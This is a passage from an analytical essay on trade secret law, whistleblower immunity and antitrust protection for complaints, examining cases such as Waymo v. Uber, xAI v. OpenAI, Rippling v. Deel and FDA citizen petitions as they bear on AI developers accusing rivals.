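In the order, Alsup applied the same reasoning to stronger evidence of concealment, unrelated to Jacobs. In March 2016 Levandowski told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that he had five discs of Google information, and he soon reported destroying them. Uber did not disclose this to Waymo until June 2017, in violation of a court order. Alsup decided to tell the jury about the late disclosure and the violation, but he noted that even jurors who thought Uber had hidden the episode deliberately might conclude that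 it had a reason other than covering up theft.

Like Musk, Waymo had to accept scrutiny of its own conduct in return. If it presented evidence about Uber's intelligence gathering or disappearing messages, Uber could respond that Waymo did the same things.

Waymo also damaged its credibility by complaining too much. Before the letter surfaced, it had listed 23 examples of what it considered misconduct by Uber in the lawsuit. Alsup wholly or largely excluded nine of them and agreed to tell the jury about three himself. He wrote that Waymo had "whined", often without good reason, which made it hard to pick out the legitimate complaints. He suspected that Waymo was attacking Uber's character because it could not prove its case. A rival with a few well-supported allegations does better to leave out the weaker ones.

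### The settlement and the apology

The trial opened in February 2018, but the companies settled before a verdict, so no jury decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Waymo received a stake in Uber worth $245 million, according to a headline in a press list from Susman Godfrey (2025), a law firm in the case. That was about an eighth of the damages Waymo had estimated. The settlement amount does not show how much the letter helped Waymo.

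Several colleagues Jacobs had accused sued him for libel, and their lawyer called the letter "character assassination for cash". Jacobs settled in 2021. A New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald says that he apologised to them that June, wrote that he had never intended to suggest they broke the law, and retracted the allegations of wiretapping employees, hacking governments and stealing trade secrets.

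Halunen had described some of the hacking in great detail, including a program that made automated requests to a taxi website and collected about 35,000 drivers' records. A reader could easily have taken that detail as a sign that the account was true.

The apology also calls for some caution, because Jacobs wrote it to end a lawsuit against him, on terms that are still secret, just as Halunen had written the letter to win a settlement. Jacobs's sworn testimony is better evidence than either document. By the time he testified, he had backed away from the letter's claims about Waymo and said he was unsure whether his colleagues had broken the law.

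Jacobs is not reported to have retracted his claims about the disappearing messages, the legal training or bribery. Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, confirmed that the messaging app Wickr was "used often at Uber when I came in", according to The Drive's *Uber Lawyer Says Ex-Employee Who Made Spying Allegations Is Trying to Blackmail*. No public evidence supports the bribery allegation.

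The colleagues later confirmed some of the surveillance to the New York Times. They said that they had filmed Waymo's test routes in Arizona, and that Uber had someone follow Jean Liu, the head of the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi. They agreed that a contractor had recorded members of Liu's group, but denied that this was wrong. Halunen had written of teams infiltrating private event spaces, but Nick Gicinto, who helped run the surveillance, said the contractor was sitting in a hotel lobby when the group sat down beside him. Gicinto said he asked Uber's lawyers what to do with the recording.

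In November 2017, Uber dismissed two of the other men named in the letter, Clark and the security chief Joe Sullivan, for their role in concealing a data breach. The timing made it look as if the company had confirmed Jacobs's story.

Uber had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Jacobs's allegations, but the findings never became public. Jacobs's former colleagues say they were told that the firm had cleared them. Without a public report, they could not use that result to answer the letter, which anyone could read online. The allegations had been public for nearly four years by the time of Jacobs's retraction, and the colleagues said that employers, friends and relatives were still asking about them.

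## Trade secret law: reporting to the authorities and leaking to a competitor

Under US trade secret law, an insider can give officials confidential evidence of a suspected violation without being liable for the disclosure. This protection doesn't cover sending the same document to a competitor, and the competitor may be liable too. Waymo avoided this problem with the Jacobs letter because it got the letter through a court. The main statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), lets companies sue in federal court over stolen secrets and gives whistleblowers limited immunity.

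### What counts as a secret, and as taking one

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business or technical information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

An AI developer's training methods easily meet this standard. A document recording that the developer skipped a safety test is a harder case. Any unpublished test methods or results in it could help a competitor, so they probably qualify. The fact that nobody ran the test would not help anyone build a better model. The developer could argue that this fact is still valuable because rivals would profit from exposing it, but that argument seems weak. One document will often contain both kinds of information, and the engineer's employment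 contract probably requires them to keep all of it confidential.

A company misappropriates a trade secret if it acquires the secret and knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or inducing a person to break a duty of secrecy. It also does so if it discloses or uses a secret without the owner's consent and has reason to know that the secret came from someone who owed the owner a duty of secrecy, as employees usually do. A company can therefore be liable for publishing a rival's secret even if it never asked for it.

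A court can award damages and, if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, additional damages of up to twice that amount. It can also make an owner that sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees. Criminal liability requires more, including an intent to benefit someone other than the owner and knowledge that the owner will be harmed. Under U.S. law, people who steal trade secrets, or who knowingly buy or receive stolen ones, face up to 10 years in prison. An organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater.

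### xAI's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. In June she dismissed the case again, this time without allowing an amendment. Her reasoning would also apply to safety documents, although the dispute did not involve them.

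In its first complaint, xAI pointed to eight employees who had left within a short period, most of them for OpenAI. One had reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. Two had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took files. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports Lin's view that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees" but had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged the thefts or that anyone used the secrets at OpenAI. She worried that a looser rule would make companies liable whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job.

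xAI then concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI had asked him to discuss a past project knowing that he worked on training methods for Grok 4, xAI's model. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about their work. To show inducement, xAI needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal something confidential. OpenAI's continued interest in hiring him could have counted, but only if it knew or should have known that he had disclosed trade secrets.

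xAI's best new fact was that the first page of Li's slides was marked "confidential material". Lin found this too ambiguous. xAI had not alleged that Li displayed the slides, and his interviewers could have thought the label referred to his own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Even if they realised that the information was xAI's, they might have taken it for something sensitive that fell short of a trade secret. She contrasted the label with one in an earlier case, where the biotechnology company Genentech alleged that the defendant had received a report bearing Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only", along with an instruction not to show it to others. A leaked safety report would often look more like Genentech's document than Li's slides.

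Lin also ruled that acquiring a secret requires active conduct, so a company that passively receives one has not misappropriated it. On this view, a developer that opens an unsolicited email from a rival's engineer is not liable for receiving it, but could still be liable for disclosure if it sent the attachment to a reporter.

Other judges do not have to follow Lin's decision, and xAI appealed in July. Courts have let better-supported claims proceed. In a Delaware case described by the National Law Review, a magistrate judge recommended allowing a claim that InformData had acquired a competitor's software with reason to know that someone had obtained it improperly.

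Apple filed a similar suit against OpenAI in July. *File first, pay later*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, classes Apple's complaint as viable and xAI's as not viable. Apple has since said that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, and it called this "misappropriation at the organizational level" (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). The number of employees alone should not be enough to make a complaint viable, since xAI also had a cluster of departures. In November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of stealing trade secrets (Hines 2026, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*).

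### Rippling's case against Deel

Rippling alleges the direct link that xAI could not. In March 2025 it accused Deel, a competitor in payroll and human resources software, of paying a Rippling employee in Ireland, Keith O'Brien, to pass on confidential information. Fortune (2025) reported that O'Brien confirmed this in an affidavit to an Irish court. Deel denies the allegations.

Deel's defence, as Rippling describes it, is close to the passive receipt that Lin considered lawful. Rippling's *Facing sanctions for obstructing court orders, Deel finally unveils a defense* says Deel admits sending O'Brien $6,000 through the bank account of its chief operating officer's wife, but maintains that the money was for living expenses and that it never asked for the information. The post also says Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, remembers asking O'Brien whether Rippling had certain French payroll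 features. Rippling's summary is hostile, but if it is accurate, the concealed payment and the question make it much harder to believe that Deel was a passive recipient.

Bloomberg Law's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel (1)* (2026) reported that Judge Charles Breyer said in February 2026 that Rippling's trade secret and racketeering claims could go ahead. His written ruling, quoted in Rippling's *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice*, noted that the payment through the executive's wife supported an inference that the executive knew about the scheme. Breyer had to assume at that stage that Rippling's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether they were.

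On 25 September Breyer refused to reconsider that ruling or to block O'Brien's testimony. Deel had objected that O'Brien declined to answer more than 100 questions and requests, partly by invoking his right not to incriminate himself. Breyer found that Deel had turned down assurances from O'Brien's lawyer that O'Brien would stop doing so, according to *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026). Breyer sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration and let Deel pursue some of its claims that Rippling had misled clients. The case has not gone to trial.

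O'Brien had also reported Rippling to the Irish authorities for allegedly violating sanctions on Russia. He later said he had done so at Deel's prompting, according to Axios' *Deel replies to Rippling's espionage allegations* (2025). Deel says he was a genuine whistleblower and that Rippling frightened him into inventing the spying story. It has also argued that Rippling sued to distract from documents he leaked to the press about payments to Russia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deel Says Rippling Suit Based on Whistleblower Activity (1)* (2025).

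Deel alleged in turn that Rippling had planted an insider at Deel and, according to Ynet's *Israeli fintech Deel and U.S. rival Rippling face off*, that Rippling had paid O'Brien too. Deel also complained in a statement that Rippling attacked competitors with "frivolous regulatory complaints". O'Brien says Deel had him do roughly the same to Rippling.

O'Brien could have been a paid spy and still have reported a real sanctions violation. Investigators can check Rippling's payment records no matter who prompted him to come forward. But if Deel paid for his report, he would have found it very hard to claim the American whistleblower immunity.

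### The whistleblower immunity, clause by clause

Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal.

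The word "individual" excludes companies. A rival developer that sends officials a leaked document could cite another clause, under which the chapter does not prohibit disclosures made in accordance with the immunity. That clause might excuse sending the document, but not bribing someone to get it.

"In confidence" rules out posting a document online or giving it to a newspaper. The officials must also be American, so O'Brien's report to the Irish authorities would not have qualified, nor would an engineer's report to the European Commission. "Indirectly" presumably allows an engineer to send evidence through someone else, such as a colleague who already works with the regulator. A competitor that offered to pass the evidence on could read and exploit it, which is hard to reconcile with a disclosure in confidence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend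 Trade Secrets Act* (2017) explains that Congress limited disclosure to "trusted intermediaries", meaning officials and lawyers with their own duties of confidentiality.

The strictest word in the provision is "solely". An engineer who reports a violation and also hopes the report will hurt a manager they dislike probably keeps the immunity, because the disclosure itself still serves only to report the violation. A disclosure made partly in exchange for money or a job from a competitor would be much harder to defend.

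The immunity applies only to liability under federal and state trade secret law. It does not expressly bar claims for breach of contract, and the statute expressly does not authorise unlawful access to material. An engineer who breaks into a restricted folder to find evidence can be liable for that even if the later report to officials is immune. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, which matters for outside safety testers. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, and they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from a worker they did not notify.

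### How courts have applied it

According to Trading Secrets (2018), the first employee to win on this immunity seems to have been the plaintiff in *Christian v. Lannett*, which a federal court in Pennsylvania decided in March 2018. She had sued the drug company Lannett for sex and disability discrimination after losing her job. During discovery she gave her lawyer more than 22,000 pages of company documents, which the lawyer then produced to Lannett. Lannett responded with a trade secret claim, which the court dismissed.

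Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* pointed out that the court accepted an ordinary employment dispute as a "suspected violation of law", which suggests a broad reading of the phrase. But the facts were unusually favourable to the employee. Litigation rules required her to hand over the documents, and they went back to the company that owned them. The case is little guide to how a court would treat an engineer who takes documents before anyone has sued.

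*Unum Group v. Loftus*, decided in Massachusetts in 2016, is closer to that situation. Cameras recorded Loftus leaving the insurer's building with boxes of documents a few days after he had been interviewed in an internal investigation. He said he had given them only to his lawyer, to pursue a case against the company. The judge refused to dismiss Unum's claim because Loftus had not yet filed a case, so nothing confirmed that this was his purpose. The court also ordered him to surrender the documents, destroy his copies and describe in an affidavit how he had shared any of them with other people.

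IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* counted four rulings on the immunity and found that Christian was the only employee to establish it at the outset. She was also the only one who sued before her employer did. When the employer sues first, a judge at that stage looks mainly at the employer's version of events. The immunity also has limits. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, a computer fraud claim survived against an employee who had taken a laptop and forwarded confidential information to her personal email.

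Four early cases are too few to predict how a court would treat an AI engineer, but they suggest that an honest whistleblower may have to pay for months of litigation before the immunity takes effect. That gives an employer that suspects a leak a reason to sue quickly, and an engineer a reason to see a lawyer before copying anything.

### Is a broken voluntary promise a "violation of law"?

The immunity does not mention ethics or public safety, and a developer that breaks a promise made in a blog post has not necessarily broken any law, so the engineer needs to connect the promise to a legal duty. California's SB 53 creates such a duty for the largest developers by requiring them to follow their published safety frameworks. In other cases, a developer that advertises a safety test it did not run may have deceived its customers, and one that tells shareholders it ran the test may have misled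 investors.

The engineer only has to suspect a violation, so the immunity should still apply if the regulator later decides there was none. *Christian* also supports counting a broad range of laws. The hardest case would be a private agreement between developers, such as one to pause training if a model passes some threshold. Breaking it might be a breach of contract, but courts have not settled whether that is a violation of law under the statute. If the agreement is not even a contract, the engineer has very little basis for claiming immunity.

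Asking a lawyer is safer than going straight to an official here, because the immunity covers investigating a suspected violation as well as reporting one. An engineer who honestly thinks a broken promise may be illegal can show a lawyer the document to find out. Going through a lawyer does not protect an engineer who knows that breaking the promise was lawful and simply thinks the public should hear about it.

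### Does a rival's lawyer count as "an attorney"?

A rival could base an argument on the wording of the main immunity, which refers to "an attorney". The next paragraph, on retaliation lawsuits, refers to "the attorney of the individual". Congress evidently could have specified the whistleblower's own lawyer in the main clause but did not. Read literally, the clause could therefore cover the general counsel of a competing developer.

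A court would probably reject that reading if the lawyer represented the competitor. A lawyer owes confidentiality to the client and may have to tell the client anything important to its interests. Giving a secret to OpenAI's lawyer for OpenAI's use is therefore hardly different from giving it to OpenAI, and the disclosure would not be "in confidence" in a way that protects the secret's owner. The competitor's commercial interest also makes it hard to show that the only purpose was to report a violation. None of the four early rulings resolved this question.

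A competitor could instead pay for an independent lawyer who represents only the engineer. That lawyer is clearly "an attorney" and would owe confidentiality to the engineer, even though the competitor is paying. The arrangement could still be abused, for example if the competitor chose the lawyer and expected updates. A court would want to know about the payment, as would anyone deciding how much to trust the engineer's account.

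### One document and four recipients

Suppose an engineer comes across a document during normal work. The document shows that the developer skipped a test promised in its published framework, and it also contains unpublished test methods. The developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply.

| Recipient | Position of the engineer | Position of the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Immune from trade secret claims if the disclosure is confidential and solely to report the violation | May lawfully receive and investigate it |
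| The engineer's own lawyer | Immune on the same conditions | May give advice, pass it to officials in confidence or file it under seal |
| A journalist | Not immune; the developer can sue over the secret and the broken contract | Probably has a strong free speech defence if uninvolved in taking the document |
| A competitor | Not immune; could also face prosecution if the aim was to benefit the competitor | Probably not liable for passive receipt, but at risk if it paid for the document, asked for it, used it or passed it on |

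An engineer who reports to the Attorney General may still be fired, because the trade secret immunity does not prevent dismissal and the state AI laws protect only some employees against retaliation.

A journalist who publishes the test methods fits the statute's definition of misappropriation fairly closely, because the secret came from someone with a duty to keep it. The journalist's main protection is the Constitution. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court sided with a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. That case concerned wiretapping law, so it does not settle the question for trade secrets. Reporting that a company skipped a safety test is much more likely to be protected than publishing the test's technical details, and a careful editor would publish only the first.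 This protection does not extend to the engineer, who made the original disclosure.

Trade secret law protects the information in the document as well as the document itself, so paraphrasing it would not solve the competitor's problem. The competitor could forward the document to the Attorney General and argue that the statute permits this, but that argument is untested, and the competitor would have to explain how it got the document. If the engineer's message arrived uninvited, the competitor would be safer keeping the attachment away from its own researchers and suggesting that the engineer contact a lawyer or the Attorney General directly. The evidence would then reach someone who can act on it, without the competitor choosing which parts they see.

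### The European Union's rules

European law permits disclosure of secrets for more reasons and to more people. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires national courts to reject a claim against anyone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to protect the general public interest. Breaking a voluntary promise could qualify as misconduct even if it was legal. The directive does not limit this exception to individuals or to disclosures to officials and lawyers, and it has a separate exception for freedom of expression, including the press. A competitor could try to use the public interest exception, but it would have to convince a court that it was not simply trying to win customers.

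The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is stricter about whom workers may tell. It protects workers who report breaches of certain EU laws to their employer or to the authorities, whatever their motives. They may go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. But a private message to a competitor is neither a report to the authorities nor a disclosure to the public.

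## Complaints to regulators and courts as a competitive weapon

Trade secret law encourages people to take evidence of wrongdoing to officials and courts. A developer that accuses a rival there can benefit even if the accusation fails, because the rival has to spend time and money answering it. American antitrust law protects the accuser from antitrust liability unless the complaint is a sham, which is hard to prove.

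### How a failed complaint can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways of hurting a competitor. A company that sells below cost loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later, while a company that raises a rival's costs can gain immediately because the rival soon cuts its output. This can work even if the rival stays in business, and it doesn't require large cash reserves. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

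Their model has one dominant company and a group of small competitors, each of which produces until the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost) equals the market price. If their marginal cost rises, they produce less, and the dominant company can charge more for the same output. The strategy pays if that price rise is larger than the increase in the dominant company's own average cost:

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εs)]

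ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in its small competitors' marginal cost, and σ is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1 per cent, demand falls by ε per cent and the competitors' supply rises by εs per cent. If σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and εs = 2, each extra dollar of marginal cost for the competitors lets the dominant company charge 50 cents more, so it gains if the strategy adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost.

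Legal bills fit this formula badly because they are mostly fixed. Defending a lawsuit costs an AI developer the same however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. But Salop and Scheffman also observed that a large enough increase in average costs can drive companies out of a market or stop them from entering. A complaint can also delay a rival's product, which may be worth far more to the complainant than the legal bills it causes.

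Suppose a rival's new model would cut a developer's profits by $10 million a month. The developer spends $3 million on a complaint asking a regulator to delay the release, and the regulator rejects it after two months. If the rival waits for the decision, the developer keeps $20 million it would otherwise have lost and comes out $17 million ahead. A nine-day delay would cover the cost of the complaint. If courts punished one in ten such complaints, the penalty would have to exceed $170 million to make the tactic unprofitable.

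These invented figures depend on the rival waiting. If it releases the model anyway, the developer has probably wasted its $3 million.

Baumol and Ordover (1985), in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition*, raised a similar worry about antitrust law. A company losing customers to a more efficient rival can accuse that rival of monopolising the market, and so use a law meant to protect competition to prevent it. A successful private plaintiff also collects three times its losses, which adds to the temptation to sue. The Cato Institute's *Private Antitrust Enforcement* cited Baumol and Ordover on these treble damages and reported critics' complaint that such awards encourage nuisance suits.

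Economists sometimes treat a competitor's opposition to a merger as a sign that the merger is good for customers, because competitors would usually welcome one that raised prices. This rule of thumb is little help with safety complaints, because a developer can lose customers to a rival that skips expensive tests or to one that builds a better model.

### Why antitrust law protects most complaints

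The protection comes from the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965. In *Noerr*, railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Court held that this did not violate antitrust law, even if the railroads' sole purpose was to destroy their competitors. The railroads' publicists had passed off much of the material as the views of independent citizens and civic groups, so hiding a sponsor does not by itself remove the protection. In 1972 the Court extended the doctrine to complaints made to agencies and courts.

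The doctrine is based on the constitutional right to petition the government. Without the doctrine, a company that honestly reported a competitor's violation could face an antitrust suit whenever the report also helped its own business, as nearly every AI developer's report about a rival would.

The Court made an exception for shams, and its leading case on them began with a resort hotel in Palm Springs that rented films on videodisc to its guests. Columbia Pictures and seven other studios, which also supplied films to hotel rooms, sued the hotel's owners for copyright infringement and lost. The owners argued that the suit was a sham meant to suppress competition. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993), the justices set a test with two steps:

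1. The suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits".
2. Only if the suit is baseless may a court examine the motive. It then asks whether the plaintiff was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, as opposed to its outcome.

The hotel's owners failed at the first step. Other courts had ruled that showing rented videos in private screening rooms infringed copyright, so the studios had reasonable grounds to sue. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore refused to let the owners look for evidence that the studios did not care about winning, or that the damages at stake were too small to justify the cost of suing. It also warned judges not to assume that a suit was unreasonable just because it failed.

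Courts generally assume the same test applies to complaints to agencies. The developer in the example above would therefore be safe if a reasonable company could have expected the regulator to agree with the complaint, even if the developer's internal emails showed it wanted only the two months' delay.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the studios should win but thought the majority's test was too broad. He described a plaintiff who has some chance of success but would not pay for the lawsuit unless it also injured a competitor. Such a lawsuit is a way of raising rivals' costs, and it is usually legal under the majority's test. But Stevens wrote that "every litigant intends harm to his adversary", so he did not want courts to infer abuse from hostility alone.

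### Repeated complaints and false ones

The test is less settled when a company files many complaints. In its 1972 decision, the Supreme Court condemned companies that brought proceedings "with or without probable cause, and regardless of the merits". Four federal appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, treat a series of filings differently from a single lawsuit. They ask whether, across the whole series, the company filed without caring if its claims had merit.

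The First Circuit was more sceptical in *Puerto Rico Telephone Company, Inc. v. San Juan Cable LLC* (2017). OneLink, a cable company, had repeatedly asked officials and courts to stop a telephone company from offering television. The telephone company counted 24 petitions and no victories, but the trial judge grouped related motions together and treated some procedural successes as wins, which gave him 13 petitions and four victories. The appeals court accepted the telephone company's count for the sake of argument and still ruled for OneLink, because the telephone company had not properly challenged the trial judge's finding that every petition was reasonable.

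The court reasoned that a company that files 24 petitions, none of them frivolous, has probably chosen its claims with some care. It added that none of the four other appeals courts had upheld liability where every filing was reasonable. But two of the three judges joined a separate opinion that left open whether a series of reasonable filings could create liability. They worried about a monopolist filing so often that a newcomer could no longer afford to seek a licence.

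The Supreme Court has said that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" lose their immunity in adjudication, where a court or agency decides a particular case. But the 1993 decision left open whether and how far a litigant's lies could create antitrust liability. Some courts treat a serious deception as a separate ground for liability if it deprived the proceeding of its legitimacy. Others set the false statements aside and ask whether the rest of the complaint had a reasonable basis. Under that approach, a developer could invent a damaging detail about a rival and keep its immunity if the rest of its complaint was sound.

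Some complaints are hard to classify as political or adjudicatory. Lobbying legislators is political and filing evidence in a lawsuit is adjudicatory, but a letter asking an attorney general to investigate, such as the one OpenAI sent about Musk, falls somewhere between the two. The antitrust immunity doesn't excuse other offences, and knowingly lying to federal officials can be a crime.

### Drug makers' petitions to the FDA

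The best measurements of this kind of complaint come from the drug industry. Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act, for example by requiring more tests before it approves a generic drug. A company whose brand-name drug earns millions of dollars a day can gain a lot from even a short delay in generic competition.

In *Citizen Petitions: An Empirical Study* (2012), Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander studied citizen petitions to the FDA filed from 2001 to 2010. Brand-name companies filed most of them, and the FDA denied about four in five. In *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (2016), Carrier and Carl Minniti looked at petitions from 2011 to 2015 about pending applications for generics and similar drugs. The FDA denied 92 per cent of them. Companies filed 39 per cent within six months of the expiry of a patent or other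 exclusive right, and nearly all of those late petitions failed.

The agency may reject a reasonable scientific concern because its own reviewers have already dealt with it, so a high denial rate does not prove that the petitions were shams. The timing is more suspicious, because a company sincerely worried about a generic's safety would have little reason to wait until its own monopoly was about to end. But companies may learn what a generic contains only shortly before its approval, so late filing can also be innocent.

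The size of the delays is harder to establish. In its annual reports to Congress, the FDA has attributed few delayed approvals to petitions. Carrier and Minniti were more concerned, partly because the agency sometimes rejected a petition and approved the generic on the same day or soon afterwards. This timing suggests that the petition delayed the approval, but the FDA could also have finished both reviews at about the same time.

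In an extreme example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Shire ViroPharma in 2017. It alleged that ViroPharma, which Shire later bought, had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits to delay generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. The campaign began in 2006. The FDA rejected the company's petition and approved generic versions on the same day in April 2012. According to the FTC, the delay cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars.

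The FTC lost without a final ruling on whether the filings were shams. It had sued under a provision that applies when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, but ViroPharma's campaign had ended almost five years earlier. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2018, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019. Private plaintiffs can sue over past conduct, and the practitioners' article *Noerr-Pennington* (2014) cites cases about the drugs Flonase, Prograf and Skelaxin. But a remedy that arrives years later does not get the generic approved sooner.

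Congress had already tried to make petitions less useful for delay. Since 2007 the law has barred the FDA from postponing an approval because of a petition unless it decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health. Congress gave the agency 180 days to answer, then cut the limit to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must certify when they learned the information they rely on and who, if anyone, is paying them to file. The same disclosures would have exposed several of the hidden sponsors in the technology industry's campaigns. State AI laws that allow public reports do not require them.

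The FDA may also deny a petition immediately if its primary purpose is delay and it does not on its face raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue. This standard resembles the Supreme Court's two-step test, but the agency can apply it before the delay causes harm. In 2019 the FDA published guidance on the signs of a delaying petition, such as a long wait before filing or a string of petitions on the same drug. It also said it would refer suspicious cases to the FTC.

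The 2007 rule directly reduces the profit from a complaint. In the earlier example, the developer would lose $3 million if its rival could release the model while the regulator considered the complaint. Some complaints will be right, so a safety regulator using such a rule would need an exception like the FDA's for dangers that cannot wait.

### Meta and Musk against OpenAI

In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Meta argued that OpenAI should not be able to profit privately from assets it had built as a charity. It also warned that investors in other start-ups would copy the arrangement to combine tax benefits with ordinary profits. Meta relied mainly on legal argument and publicly known facts, which Bonta's office could assess without trusting Meta.

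California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not block OpenAI's restructuring, but the October 2025 agreements kept the nonprofit in control. Other critics had asked for similar protections, so it is unclear whether Meta's letter made any difference. Meta complained under its own name, unlike in its campaign against TikTok.

Musk's companies have complained about competition as well as trade secrets. In August 2025 X Corp and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, filed a complaint against Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court. Musk had threatened legal action two weeks earlier, when he accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings, according to Fortune (2025). Musk's companies claimed that building ChatGPT into the iPhone strengthened OpenAI and shut out other chatbots.

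X Corp. and xAI's main evidence that Apple's deal with OpenAI was exclusive was that Apple had integrated no other chatbot and had turned many away. Apple replied that no exclusivity agreement existed (MLex, *Apple files reply supporting dismissal of X Corp. US antitrust claims*, 2025). OpenAI said that materials in the complaint contradicted the claim, and accused Musk of lawfare, or using lawsuits as a weapon (MLex, *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement*, 2025). Judge Mark Pittman let the case continue in November 2025 without explaining why (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition*, 2025).

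In September 2026 Musk's companies permanently dropped their claims against Apple on undisclosed terms, leaving OpenAI as the defendant (Katz 2026, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The court refused to let OpenAI see the settlement because it was not relevant to the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Continuing the case against only their direct competitor fits OpenAI's account of Musk's motives, but the companies may have dropped Apple simply because the settlement gave them what they wanted from it.

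The remaining antitrust claims in Musk's California lawsuit include an allegation that OpenAI pressed investors not to fund its competitors. No court has ruled on the merits of these claims. Swift (2026) reported scepticism about them after the jury's verdict, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*.

OpenAI says that Brazil's competition regulator dismissed another of Musk's complaints in May, but doesn't describe what he alleged or what evidence he offered. The dismissal alone doesn't show that the complaint was baseless, because regulators also reject reasonable complaints that lack enough proof or fall outside their powers.

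The same Brazilian regulator, CADE, has acted on a complaint from other AI companies with an obvious commercial interest. According to a CADE commissioner's opinion (2026), the companies said that they competed directly with Meta's AI assistant and that WhatsApp, which Meta owns, had become the main way Brazilians reached their services. In March, CADE upheld an interim measure suspending WhatsApp terms that restricted AI developers' access. The complainants could point to the written terms, which the regulator could read for itself.

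OpenAI might argue that Musk's complaints form the kind of series that the Ninth Circuit examines as a whole. But it would struggle to show that he filed them without regard to their merits. His charity claims reached a jury, the Texas case survived a motion to dismiss, and even xAI's failed trade secret suit began with evidence that at least one employee had taken files.

### Accusing Chinese developers of copying

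In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using distillation to copy the abilities of American models. It said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. Later that month Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

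Anthropic's figures were specific, and it said it had traced the accounts using internet addresses, other technical data and information from industry partners. It was in a good position to detect the activity, but outsiders could not inspect its logs or repeat its analysis. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, and more than 13 million to MiniMax. A headline about DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, could therefore mislead readers about who had done most of the copying.

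Both companies stood to gain if the government restricted their Chinese competitors, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for controls on advanced chip exports. Companies outside China copy too, as Musk's admission about xAI showed. Evidence that a developer queried Claude millions of times also does not establish how much of the developer's own model's ability came from those queries.

Neither company asked for a ruling on whether the copying had happened. A congressional committee can hold hearings and propose laws, but it can't find DeepSeek liable, and it gives DeepSeek no right to examine OpenAI's evidence, which a lawsuit would. An accusation like this can therefore influence policy without anyone neutral checking the logs.

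## Legal liability for accusing a rival in public

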